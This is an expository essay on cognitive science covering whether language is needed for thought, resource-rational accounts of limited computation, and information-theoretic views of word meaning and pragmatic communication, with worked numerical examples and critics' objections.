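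Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, reply that other people with aphasia do worse on non-verbal reasoning tests. Some have difficulty seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. But one man who can do algebra without language is enough to show that algebra does not require it. Fedorenko and colleagues also point out that the language areas are close to areas that support reasoning, so a stroke can easily damage both.

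The experiments with healthy people that Lupyan and colleagues cite are more persuasive. People learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and have more trouble learning rules when something interferes with their use of language. These results are good evidence that language helps, but they don't show that anyone needs it to do these tasks.

It is harder to say whether children need language to learn how to think, because most adults with aphasia had language while they were growing up. Some deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign have little or no access to language for years. Fedorenko and colleagues stress that these children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some of their reasoning develops late. Lupyan and colleagues stress that the children have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Both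 descriptions can be true, but these children have also missed years of information from other people, so it is difficult to tell whether their problems come from lacking language as a medium for thought or from lacking that information.

Critics have challenged the brain-imaging argument too. Drijvers, Small and Skipper argue that the brain processes language in widely distributed regions that vary with context. If they are right, inactivity in the usual language areas doesn't show that a person is thinking without language.

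Language could be unnecessary for every kind of thought and still be useful for some, just as people can multiply without paper but make fewer mistakes with it. Separating these two claims removes much of the disagreement. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words and other symbols can improve performance on some tasks, and give the example of a person who reduces an array of nine objects to the word "nine". They add that the numeral "9" would work just as well, and that using it does not engage the brain's language areas.

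The evidence conflicts on whether exact arithmetic depends on language. Dehaene and colleagues concluded from the bilinguals and other evidence that it does, and Clark's account of the 98 toys builds on their conclusion. If people with severe aphasia can calculate, and the language areas are inactive during arithmetic, that conclusion is too strong. Clark could reply that numerals, not number words, make exact calculation possible, and this is enough to cover a pupil working with a pencil. Imaging people while they calculate in their heads cannot show whether they would have done better on paper.

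### Does language extend the mind?

Words could help people think without being part of anyone's mind. Rupert (2010), in *Representation in Extended Cognitive Systems*, argues against the extended mind thesis in the case of language. According to a review by the philosopher William Ramsey, the argument is that psychologists need a learner who persists over time to explain how children learn a language. A child and a book form a system that lasts only until the child closes the book, so that system cannot be what learns English over several years. This is a good reason to treat the child as the learner, but a weaker reason to deny that ten minutes of writing is a cognitive process, since a cognitive process can be brief.

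Ramsey also points to Rupert's worry that the thesis merely changes the labels. Psychologists already study how minds interact with words. If they called the words non-biological parts of the mind, they would still have to distinguish those parts from the biological ones and study how the two interact.

Clark also answers the objection, versions of which he finds in Rupert's earlier work and in Adams and Aizawa's, that a word on a page is either mere input to thinking or contributes to thinking only after the brain has translated it into something else. He replies that understanding can't always require translation into a further code, because the translation would never end. Fodor could agree and say that it ends with Mentalese. But Fodor conceded that people may do some arithmetic by applying memorised rules directly to public number symbols, as when they carry the 2. The pupil who carries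 the 4 in 347 times 6 may be doing the same.

Even so, something can be part of a calculation without being part of the person doing it. In Clark's example, a spade contributes something to the digging that the gardener's body does not, but it is not part of the gardener.

### Speech that never leaves the head

A pupil who silently repeats "two thousand and eighty-two" while working out 347 times 80 is using language entirely in their head. Clark admits that language is ambiguous, sometimes looking like part of our biological equipment and sometimes like an outside tool. In Clark's view, inner speech works in much the same way as speech we hear. One process in the brain produces words, which then become input to other processes. Clark compares this to writing while struggling to formulate a thought, and rejects the idea of an inner executive that already has the thought and uses words only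 to remember or express it.

Wheeler (2004) thinks inner rehearsal is a crucial issue for Clark's account and leaves it with significant difficulties. One is that Clark attributes much of the power of words to our seeing and hearing them, but we don't literally see or hear inner speech. Clark answers that mental images of words can be useful in the same way. If so, the usefulness of words does not depend on their being outside the skull. It seems to depend more on one process being able to put a result into a form that another can use. Silent repetition allows this, but it makes a poor record because auditory short-term memory holds little and fades quickly. The pupil also cannot put two silent lines of working side by side to compare them.

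Experimenters can test whether inner speech helps with a task by having people do it while using language for something else. Clark describes a study by Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson in which people were disoriented in a room and then had to find an object hidden in a corner. To choose the right corner, they had to combine the shape of the room with the colour of a wall. Adults could normally do this, but not while repeating recorded speech. They could still do it while tapping out a rhythm, which put at least as much load on their memory.

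Fedorenko and colleagues object that people with severe aphasia can still find their way around, and that the evidence from brain damage does not support a special role for language in combining different kinds of information. Both findings could be right if there is more than one way to do the task. A person who lost language long ago may have found another method, whereas people in an experiment lose their usual method for only a few minutes.

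People also seem to differ in how much inner speech they have. Nedergaard and Lupyan found that people who reported little of it did worse on a test of verbal memory than people who reported a lot, and were slower and less accurate at judging whether words rhymed. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts these results as a contribution but disputes the conclusion that some people have no inner speech at all. Both tests were about words, so the results provide little evidence about whether inner speech helps with other kinds of thinking.

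A simulation by Clowes and Morse, which Clark also describes, suggests that the timing may matter when an agent repeats words to itself. They evolved small neural networks to move shapes up, down, left or right on command. Networks that received only the command word never seemed to master all four tasks. Networks with a loop that constantly fed the word back usually mastered three or four. Networks that could switch the loop on and off performed best on every task and took the fewest generations to become competent. All the networks had some other form of memory, so the loop was not their only way of retaining the command. However, the networks were very simple, and the loop gave them extra connections as well as repeated words.

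Lupyan and colleagues liken the text that a language model writes before its answer to inner speech. The comparison fits in that the model may be the text's only reader. But a silently repeated number fades within seconds, while the model's tokens stay unchanged as long as they are in the context window. In this respect the model is more like the philosopher, who can go back to the exact sentence she wrote.

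## Resource rationality and the value of computation

Working out a result takes time, and so does writing it down. An agent therefore has to decide which calculations are worth doing, as well as where to keep their results. Economists and AI researchers worked on this problem for decades before Lieder and Griffiths based an account of human thinking on it.

### From the best action to the best program

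The classical theory of rational choice leaves out the cost of thinking. It holds that an agent should take the action $a^*$ with the highest expected utility:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \int u(o)\,p(o\mid a)\,do$$

Here $o$ is a possible outcome, $p(o\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to it, and $u(o)$ measures how good it is from the agent's point of view. Suppose option A is certain to be worth 0.6, while option B is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1. The expected utility of B is 0.5, so the agent should take A. That sum is easy, but a chess player who tried to compare moves by following every possible game to its end would run out of time before making a move.

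Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences and can calculate which action best satisfies them. Simon proposed that people instead set an aspiration level, the lowest result they would find satisfactory, and take the first option that reaches it. This is called satisficing. Someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 might take the second, because all its payoffs are above $5, and never look at the other five. Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper, notes that Simon's term for the general idea, "bounded rationality", first appeared in 1957.

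Satisficing is one shortcut, but we can't tell which shortcut is best just from knowing that people have limits. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), looked for a standard of rationality that a real machine could meet. A chess program that eventually finds the right move is no use if it takes $10^{50}$ times too long. Having the program first choose the best sequence of calculations for each move doesn't help much, because that choice is also a calculation, and often a harder one than choosing the move.

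Russell and Subramanian's solution was to compare whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better:

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

$\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average utility that program $l$ achieves on that machine across a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. For example, at least one of the chess programs that fit into a computer with 8 megabytes of memory must have the best expected results under tournament rules, though nobody knows which one. The definition already accounts for the time spent computing, since a program that computes for too long loses on time.

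The most accurate procedure is not always the best one. Russell and Subramanian describe a machine with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine has exactly 8 seconds, it should use the slowest. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, so its average value is 0.21. The 5-second procedure is then the better choice, because it has a 50% chance of finishing and an average value of 0.25.

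### The best method for a given brain

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this idea to people. They begin with a whole life, and define the best mind as the one, among those a given brain could support, whose actions lead to the best life on average. Nobody could calculate that, so they divide life into episodes and look for the best heuristic, or method of reaching a judgement or decision, for each. Time spent on one decision is not available for later ones, so they subtract its cost:

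$$h^*(s_0,B,E)=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\ \mathbb{E}_{P(\mathrm{result}\mid s_0,h,E,B)}\big[u(\mathrm{result})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{t_h,\rho,\lambda\mid h,s_0,B,E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)\big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $B$ is the person's brain, and $H_B$ is the set of heuristics it can carry out.
- $E$ is the environment.
- $s_0$ is the starting point, which consists of what the person has observed and what they already believe.
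- $h$ is a heuristic, and $h^*$ is the resource-rational one.
- $u(\mathrm{result})$ is the utility of the judgement, decision or change of belief that the heuristic produces.
- $t_h$ is how long the heuristic takes.
- $\rho$ is the amount of mental resources, such as memory or attention, that it uses or blocks during that time.
- $\lambda$ is what a unit of those resources would be worth elsewhere, per unit of time.
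- $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything uncertain, namely the result in the first term and the time, resources and their worth in the second.

Suppose a pupil has to say whether 347 boxes of 86 pencils contain more than 20,000 pencils. Rounding to 350 times 90 gives 31,500, which is so far above 20,000 that the pupil can safely say yes. The exact answer, 29,842, would take longer to work out and lead to the same decision. If the threshold were 30,000, the estimate would give the wrong answer, and the long multiplication would be worth doing if the mistake mattered enough.

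The formula also covers the choice between remembering something and looking it up. If looking things up is slow, it makes sense to memorise more. According to Lieder and Griffiths, Howes and colleagues (2016) were able to predict how many items people would memorise using three factors: how much people lost by misremembering, their working memory capacity and the time it took to look up what they had forgotten.

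The formula assumes that the heuristic suits the true environment, which nobody fully knows. Lieder and Griffiths therefore give a second version, in which the best heuristic is the one that performs best on average across all the environments that fit the available information. A person may have this information from experience, other people or evolution.

### When to stop gathering evidence

Lieder and Griffiths use the definition as part of a method for discovering how people think. It has five steps:

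1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and the ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms that the mind might use to approximate this solution, with the cost of the resources they use and the benefit of greater accuracy.
3. Find the algorithm in this class that makes the best trade-off between cost and accuracy.
4. Compare its predictions with data on what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind and repeat, or stop if they are already realistic enough.

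*Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) presents an earlier version with four steps, because it treats comparison and revision as a single step.

In a common experiment, people watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right. They work at their own pace and try to earn as many points per second as they can. Psychologists often assume that a person keeps a running total of the evidence for one direction minus the evidence for the other, and answers when the total reaches a threshold. A higher threshold reduces mistakes but leaves less time for further judgements. Bogacz and colleagues (2006) worked out the threshold that earns the most points per second. Holmes and Cohen (2014) found that people wait for more evidence than this threshold requires, although psychologists had often concluded that people decide too quickly. At the fifth step,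 a researcher might ask whether people dislike mistakes more than the points system assumes.

A similar analysis can make sense of a habit that looks irrational. Suppose one of two levers pays out each time, the left one 70% of the time and the right one 30%. Always pulling the left lever wins 70% of the time, but people tend to pull each lever about as often as it pays out, which wins only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Vul and colleagues (2014) showed that people would choose this way if they imagined the outcome once before each choice and pulled the lever that paid out in their imagination.

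Imagining the outcome three times and going with the majority would raise the win rate to about 61%, but it takes longer. If imagining each case takes one second and pulling the lever takes three, an agent wins 8.7 times a minute with one case and 6.1 times with three. If pulling the lever takes 100 seconds, three cases are slightly better, with 21.4 wins an hour instead of 20.7. Vul and colleagues found that a single case is best when the action takes at most three times as long as imagining it, and that the best number of cases rises with the stakes. Consistent with this, other studies have found that people choose the better option more consistently when they can win more money.

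### The value of one more step

The comparison so far has been between complete methods, but an agent in the middle of a problem also has to decide whether to take one more step. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that it should choose the step with the highest value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes this value as the expected improvement in the decision from taking the step and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the steps involved. If no step has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

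Calculating this exactly is usually impractical, because it requires the agent to consider every way in which its thinking might continue. A simpler version treats the next step as if it were the last:

$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(c,b)=\mathbb{E}\big[U(B')\big]-U(b)-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here $b$ is what the agent believes now, $c$ is the step it is considering, and $B'$ is what it will believe afterwards, which it cannot yet know. $U$ is the expected utility of the option that looks best under a given set of beliefs. Griffiths and colleagues leave $U(b)$ out of their formula. This doesn't change which step comes out best, but an agent needs $U(b)$ to decide whether to stop.

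The choice between A and B shows how this works. Without checking, the agent takes A and gets 0.6. If it checks B first, half the time it will find that B is worth 0.9 and take it, and half the time it will find that B is worth 0.1 and take A. Its expected result is then

$$0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.6=0.75$$

Checking therefore improves the expected result by 0.15, and is worth doing if the effort it takes is worth less than that. The improvement comes entirely from cases where the agent changes its mind. If A were worth 0.95, the agent would take A whatever it found out about B, so even a check that took very little effort would be a waste.

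Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too early. Suppose that checking B takes two steps, each of which subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff, and that the agent learns nothing about B's value until it finishes the second. Taking both steps is worthwhile, since they subtract 0.10 in total and improve the expected result by 0.15. But an agent that treats the first step as its last will expect to lose 0.05 and gain nothing, so it will take A without checking. Intermediate computations are often worthwhile only because later steps use them. For example, when a pupil multiplies 347 by 86, working out that 347 × 6 is 2,082 doesn't answer the question, but the pupil uses it to get the final answer.

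The same problem arises when each step provides some evidence but not enough to change the decision. Callaway and colleagues imagine an official who runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not make the official confident enough to decide against evacuating a city, but two or more might. If the official considers only the next simulation, it can seem pointless to run any.

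*Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that whenever an agent that looks one step ahead would continue thinking, an agent that plans perfectly would too, so the first agent may stop too early but never too late. The paper also proves that if every step reduces utility by the same amount, the expected number of steps under the best policy is at most the value of knowing everything relevant divided by that amount. In the example, knowing B's value for certain is worth 0.15 and each step reduces utility by 0.05, so the best policy takes at most three steps on average.

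Looking one step ahead can still be useful. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald acknowledge that treating each step as the last is untenable in general. But their Othello program made this assumption and soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining far fewer positions.

Callaway and colleagues developed a better approximation. They took the one-step value as a lower limit on the benefit of thinking and the value of perfect information as an upper limit, and had a program learn from experience how to weight the two. They tested it on a task where an agent could consider up to 29 pieces of evidence before making a yes-or-no prediction. The program scored within about 5% of the best possible result. Where it was worth considering more than one piece of evidence, it did between 7% and 36% better than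 looking one step ahead. When the penalty for thinking was high, the one-step value was accurate by itself, because a second step was rarely worthwhile.

### Who works out the best method

A person who tried to solve Lieder and Griffiths' formula before every decision would spend far more effort on choosing a method than the method could save. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to solve it, because they believe people already have good methods for most decisions from evolution, childhood development and lifelong learning. A person usually only has to apply a simple rule. With machines, the designer can do this work in advance, which is why Russell and Subramanian define the best program rather than the best deliberation.

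This reply is more convincing for some abilities than for others. Lieder and Griffiths accept that evolution needs strong pressure over a long time, that learning needs enough relevant experience, and that neither will single out the best method if many others work almost as well. Writing is too recent for evolution to have adapted people to it much, so a pupil's sense of when to reach for a pencil must come mainly from learning. Learning may also explain why the best Tetris players in Destefano and colleagues' study made few extra moves.

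In a commentary on the article, Ma and Woodford object that Lieder and Griffiths don't explain how this learning works. People would need to know what their environment is like to recognise the best method for it, and they can't be certain of that from limited experience. Lieder and Griffiths concede that people may need rough rules even for choosing between rules, and they don't expect the results to be perfect.

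Davis and Marcus argue that human thinking often produces very bad results. People die while taking selfies, parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and most of us can remember decisions that went wrong because we were too impatient to think. They also note that we recognise hundreds of faces from school but can't remember a ten-digit passport number. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a good method has to do well on average over all the situations a person might meet, so it can still fail in some. They add that human memory may suit the conditions in which it evolved, when knowing people mattered and passport numbers did not exist.

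Lieder and Griffiths are right that a few bad decisions do not show that a method is bad. Their explanation of the passport number is weaker, because one could explain almost any failure of memory in a similar way. To support it, they would need independent evidence about what people had to remember in the past.

### Whether the costs could explain anything

A similar problem affects the costs in the formula. Researchers who can choose these costs freely can make almost any behaviour look like the best use of limited resources. Davis and Marcus point out that the account becomes meaningless at the extreme, since every brain does what its structure allows. Lewis and Howes worry that the separate cost term gives researchers extra freedom, and call for a theory of what mental effort costs. Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that researchers assume a shortage of time when they study decisions, a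 shortage of storage when they study memory, and a limit on the number of variables when they study reasoning. They would prefer to explain all three with a single limit on how much information a channel can carry.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that a shortage of time differs from a shortage of memory, and that a limit on information does not account for how much calculation someone can do with it. They agree that researchers should measure people's limits independently where possible, and otherwise judge a model by whether it predicts things it was not designed to fit. They also admit that people's limits are hard to measure, which can make their models difficult to refute in practice.

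Some of the research meets this standard. Lieder and colleagues (2017) had a computer search for the best way to choose between bets when it takes effort to find out what each one pays. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the computer found a method that psychologists had not described before: look only at what each bet pays in the most likely case, and take the first bet that pays enough. In a later experiment, people used this method in the situations where the model predicted they would. Because that prediction could have failed, the result is much better evidence than a model that fits old data.

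People also fall short of what these models prescribe. In one line of work on planning, they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, and followed the best strategy about 55% of the time. So a particular model can fail, but the general assumption that people use their resources well is much harder to refute, because a researcher can always propose that thinking uses another resource the model left out.

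This is less of a problem for a language model, because engineers can directly measure the time and computation it uses. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's figure of 2.15 milliseconds per token comes from timing a processor, and nobody chose it to explain the model's behaviour. But someone still has to decide how much extra time a better answer is worth.

### A method, a claim and a standard

The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev accepts resource-rational analysis as a method but objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes turn it into a claim about people, as when they describe human decision-making as "surprisingly resource-rational". Rahnev argues that the method could not establish that people are resource-rational, because researchers can adjust their assumptions until the behaviour looks rational. He adds that people often fall short of the best possible performance even in simple laboratory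 tasks, and that to work out what would be best, one would need to describe every environment that a person and their ancestors had ever encountered.

Rahnev compares thinking to running. Almost nobody tries to sprint for 1,000 metres, which shows that people adapt to their limits, but not that they jog at the best possible pace. Knowing how quickly their muscles tire would still help.

Lieder and Griffiths largely agree. They say they assume people are resource-rational to narrow down the ways the mind might work, not to argue that people are rational, and that successful models show only that the assumption is useful. This defends the method well, but it withdraws some of what the article appeared to claim. The dispute matters less to someone designing an agent, because a method can be worth using whether or not people already use it.

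Lieder and Griffiths also propose resource rationality as a standard for judging people. They want to redefine a "cognitive bias" as a departure from the best use of limited resources, rather than from logic or probability theory. The philosopher Matteo Colombo asks why anyone ought to meet this standard. Philosophers have defended the older standards by arguing, for example, that a person whose beliefs violate the laws of probability would accept a set of bets certain to lose money. Colombo says these arguments are disputed and may not carry over to resource rationality. It is also unclear when a departure from this standard counts as a mistake, if even a resource-rational person sometimes has to choose a method by a rough rule.

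Lieder and Griffiths reply that expected utility theory justifies their standard, because the standard describes the best an agent can do for its own goals with the abilities it has. This reply will persuade only people who already accept expected utility theory. Lieder and Griffiths also say that researchers should judge people's rationality relative to their goals, limits and surroundings, and that general verdicts on whether people are rational mean little.

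Christopher Kalbach, also in a commentary, argues that we can't infer how people ought to think from how evolution made them. Kalbach adds that the standard has absurd results, because Lieder and Griffiths would have to call Timon, the meerkat in *The Lion King*, rational and Galileo irrational. Timon's belief that the stars are fireflies stuck in the sky takes almost no effort and does him no harm, whereas Galileo spent years studying the heavens.

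Lieder and Griffiths answer that it depends on what a person values. For someone who values knowledge above everything else, thousands of hours of astronomy can be an excellent use of limited resources. This accounts for Galileo, but only by taking his values as given. An agent with no interest in the stars would still have no reason to give up the fireflies to study them.

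## Language as a compressed channel

Lieder and Griffiths write mainly about decisions, memory and attention, and give language only about a paragraph. They cite the linguist George Zipf, who proposed in 1949 that speakers use as little effort as they can while still being understood. Other researchers have used this idea to explain why some words are shorter than others, and similar trade-offs between effort and accuracy to explain how languages name colours and relatives. Lieder and Griffiths treat this work as an instance of resource rationality, but most of it developed alongside theirs, and much of its mathematics comes from the information theory Claude Shannon published in 1948.

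Information theory is relevant because people rarely put everything they have in mind into words. A pupil who tells a friend that 347 times 86 is "about thirty thousand" gives a compressed version of the answer. This version is easier to say and remember than 29,842, but the friend can't recover the exact number from it.

### Bits, rate and distortion

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Reporting the flip of a fair coin takes one bit, and reporting which of eight equally likely horses won a race takes three. More generally, learning that an event with probability $p$ has happened provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, so less likely events provide more information.

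The rate of a message is the number of bits it carries, and its distortion is the difference between the original and what the reader recovers. Suppose a count of pencils is equally likely to be any whole number below 100,000. Stating it exactly takes 16.6 bits, while giving only its range, such as 20,000 to 29,999, takes 3.3 bits. The range is enough for someone who wants to know whether there are at least 20,000 pencils, but not for someone who has to add the count to another number. So the right measure of distortion depends on what the message is for. Lieder and Griffiths point out that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is much worse than confusing two edible mushrooms.

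Rate-distortion theory is about how few bits a message can carry if the average distortion has to stay within some limit $D$:

$$R(D)=\min_{p(\hat x\mid x)\,:\ \mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat x)]\le D} I(X;\hat X)$$

Here $x$ is the original, $\hat x$ is what the reader recovers, and $d$ measures the distortion between them. $I(X;\hat X)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the recovered version provides about the original. The minimum is taken over every way of turning originals into recovered versions that keeps the distortion within the limit.

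Suppose someone flips a fair coin 1,000 times and wants to send a friend the results. A perfect record takes 1,000 bits. A simple way to halve this is to report 500 flips and let the friend guess the rest. On average, half of the guesses will be wrong, so the overall error rate is 25%. A better way is to divide the flips into groups of three and report only whether each group has more heads or more tails. The friend then writes down three heads or three tails. This is right for two of the eight possible patterns and gets one flip wrong in the other six, so the error rate is again 25%, but the message uses only a third of a bit per flip instead of half a bit.

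Encoding much longer groups together works better still. For a fair coin, the lowest possible rate per flip is

$$R(D)=1-H(D),\qquad H(D)=-D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

where $D$ is the fraction of errors, up to one half. $H(0.11)$ is almost exactly 0.5, so a sender who tolerates 11% errors needs only half a bit per flip.

To see why, suppose the friend has a rough copy with 110 mistakes and wants to correct them. A list of which 110 flips are wrong takes about 500 bits. Together, the rough copy and the list give the perfect record, which takes 1,000 bits, so the rough copy must contain at least the other 500. Shannon's theory also shows that a sender can get as close to this limit as they like by encoding long enough sequences. The first few errors allowed save the most bits. Allowing 1% errors reduces the rate by 8%, and at 50% the sender needn't send anything, because the friend could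 do as well by guessing.

### How languages divide up the colours

A word also conveys only roughly what the speaker had in mind, since "red" covers many shades. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) investigated whether the colour words of real languages compress colours efficiently. They used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips, and similar data for American English.

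Their model has a speaker and a listener. The speaker thinks of a chip, but only with the precision of human colour vision, so what she has in mind is a fuzzy region of similar colours around it. She picks a word. The listener, who knows how speakers use their words, then works out how likely each colour is given the word. The best vocabulary minimises

$$I(M;W)-\beta\, I(W;Y)$$

where $M$ is what the speaker has in mind, $W$ is the word and $Y$ is the colour. The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary. In the plain words of *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023), it is higher the more a word tells about the speaker's mental representation. A language with one word for every colour has a complexity of zero. Two equally common words with a sharp boundary between them would give it one bit, and a separate word for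 each of the 330 chips would give it up to 8.4. The second term is accuracy, or how much the word tells the listener about the colour, and $\beta$ is how much accuracy matters compared with complexity.

This method is called the information bottleneck because everything the listener learns about the colour has to pass through the word. It is a form of the rate-distortion trade-off, where the rate is complexity and the distortion is the difference between what the speaker had in mind and what the listener reconstructs. When $\beta$ is at most 1, the best vocabulary has a single word. As $\beta$ increases, categories split at certain values of $\beta$ and new words become worthwhile. This pattern resembles some theories of how languages acquire colour words.

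Zaslavsky and colleagues found that every language they examined was close to the theoretical limit, with an average accuracy only 0.18 below that of the best vocabularies of the same complexity. When they used an older measure of complexity, which counts a language's common colour words, the shortfall was 0.70. The best vocabularies in the bottleneck model also divided the colours more like real languages do, with an average difference score of 0.21, compared with 0.47 under the older measure. They also tested the model on languages they had left out when estimating how often speakers have each colour in mind, to check that it did not merely fit the data.

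But they had to infer those frequencies from the naming data because they had no direct record of what people in these societies talk about. They also set $\beta$ separately for each language, so the result is good evidence that languages are efficient for their level of complexity, but it doesn't explain why some are more complex than others.

The same researchers argue in a second paper, *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), that efficient vocabularies can have soft boundaries. Speakers of one language often disagree about whether a borderline color chip is green or blue. The model suggests that this need not be a defect, because a sharp boundary would add complexity to separate shades that are nearly the same.

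### Choosing what to say

A vocabulary limits what a single word can convey, but a speaker can always use more words. Someone whose language has one word for green and blue can say "like the sky" or "like a leaf". *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes the common view that all languages can express the same thoughts, although they may need different kinds of sentence. On this view, each time a speaker talks, she must again choose between a short description that may be misunderstood and a longer one that takes more effort.

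Michael Frank and Noah Goodman's rational speech act model describes this choice. The speaker prefers utterances that make the listener likely to recover her meaning, and avoids costly ones:

$$S(u\mid m)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L(m\mid u)-C(u)]\big),\qquad L'(m\mid u)\propto S(u\mid m)\,P(m)$$

$S(u\mid m)$ is the probability that a speaker who means $m$ says $u$, and $L(m\mid u)$ is the probability that a listener who hears $u$ takes it to mean $m$. $C(u)$ is the effort of producing $u$, and $\alpha$ is how reliably the speaker chooses the better utterance. The second formula describes a more sophisticated listener, $L'$, who knows how the speaker chooses and how likely each meaning was before the speaker said anything, $P(m)$.

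Suppose there are three faces. One has only a moustache, another has glasses and a moustache, and the third has a hat and glasses. The speaker may say only "moustache", "glasses" or "hat". If words cost nothing, all faces are equally likely and $\alpha$ is 1, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each of the two faces with glasses a probability of 50%.
2. A speaker who means the face with the hat says "hat" two times out of three, because nobody could misunderstand it. A speaker who means the face with glasses and a moustache has no such word, and says "glasses" half the time.
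3. A listener who knows this and hears "glasses" gives the face with the moustache a probability of 60%, since a speaker who meant the other one would probably have said "hat".

Repeating the last two steps raises the 60% to 69%. The cost of words can remove this effect. If saying "hat" has a cost of 0.69 in the model's units, a speaker who means the face with the hat says "glasses" half the time too. The listener is back to 50%, because not hearing "hat" is no longer evidence about which face the speaker means.

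Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, connected this model to rate-distortion theory. They proved that the rounds of reasoning improve a combination of the speaker's expected utility and the randomness of her choices. They interpret randomness as a lack of effort, since picking words precisely is harder than picking them at random. They also showed that expected utility alone can go down from one round to the next, although other researchers had conjectured that each round would increase it.

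They then replaced the randomness term with the number of bits that utterances carry about meanings. Speaker and listener now jointly minimise

$$I(M;U)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[V],\qquad V=\log L(m\mid u)-C(u)$$

where $U$ is the utterance. This is the rate-distortion trade-off again, with the speaker's utility in place of distortion. In practice the change makes the speaker favour words that she uses often for other meanings too.

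Both models predict people's guesses well in an online game with words and faces like those above, with correlations of 0.98 for the original and 0.97 for the rate-distortion version. The original reached its best fit after one round of reasoning, and the rate-distortion version after five. These results are weak evidence for either model because the game has just three words and three faces, and the literal meanings alone rule out four of the nine combinations. The comparison also left out the effort of producing each word, so it can't show whether people weigh that effort against clarity.

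### How much to think about the listener

Choosing words is only part of a speaker's effort, because she also has to consider what the listener can see and knows. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, applied resource rationality to this. In their model, a person gives the other's point of view a weight $w$ between 0 (ignoring it) and 1 (taking it fully into account), and chooses the weight that maximises

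$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid w)-c\,w$$

Success means the listener picks the right object, and $c$ is the penalty for taking the other person's viewpoint fully into account. When $c$ is 0.1, so that doing this is as bad as losing ten percentage points of success, the best weight to give the other's viewpoint in the simulation is 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener. Each person's best weight depends on what they expect of the other. For example, a speaker can be brief if she thinks the listener will allow for what she can't see.

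In their first experiment, 83 pairs of people communicated by text. Both partners saw a grid of nine cells with objects that varied in shape, colour and texture, and the speaker had to tell the listener which object to click. On half of the trials, curtains hid two of the cells from the speaker but not from the listener. If the speaker could see only one star, "the star" seemed enough, but there might have been another behind a curtain.

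Speakers added an average of 1.25 words when curtains hid some cells and no visible object had the same shape as the target. On trials without curtains, they added 0.56 words when they could see a second object of that shape. The hidden cells never contained an object of the target's shape, so the extra words weren't needed, but the speakers couldn't have known that.

The experiment is good evidence that people make an effort for their listeners, but it doesn't show that they limit that effort. Hawkins and colleagues estimated that speakers gave the possibility of hidden objects a weight close to 1, the highest value the model allows. They suggest that the task was too easy for the effort to matter.

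The second experiment, with 116 pairs, was harder. It repeated a 2003 study by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, in which speakers followed a script that was ambiguous for the listener. For example, the speaker asked for "the tape" when both people could see a cassette tape but only the listener could see a roll of sticky tape. Listeners should have realised that the speaker couldn't mean the roll, but with scripted instructions they chose wrongly 51% of the time. When speakers gave their own instructions, which were longer and more specific, this fell to 20%.

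Keysar's results seemed to show that people are bad at considering what others can see. Hawkins and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that listeners make less effort because they expect speakers to be clear. In support of this, errors fell from 43% on the first ambiguous item to 30% on the fourth, as if listeners had learned to compensate for an unhelpful partner. But the software told both people whenever the listener made a mistake, and let them try again. Listeners may have learned from this feedback to beware of hidden objects, without judging how much effort the speaker was making.

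### Sharing the effort and repairing mistakes

In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths' article, the linguist Mark Dingemanse objects that they consider only individual minds. People in conversation can share the effort of communicating, and don't have to get everything across in one attempt. A listener who hasn't understood can say "huh?" or "who?", and this happens at least once every 84 seconds on average. Dingemanse reports that people in different cultures make these repairs in ways that keep the pair's combined effort low, not just their own.

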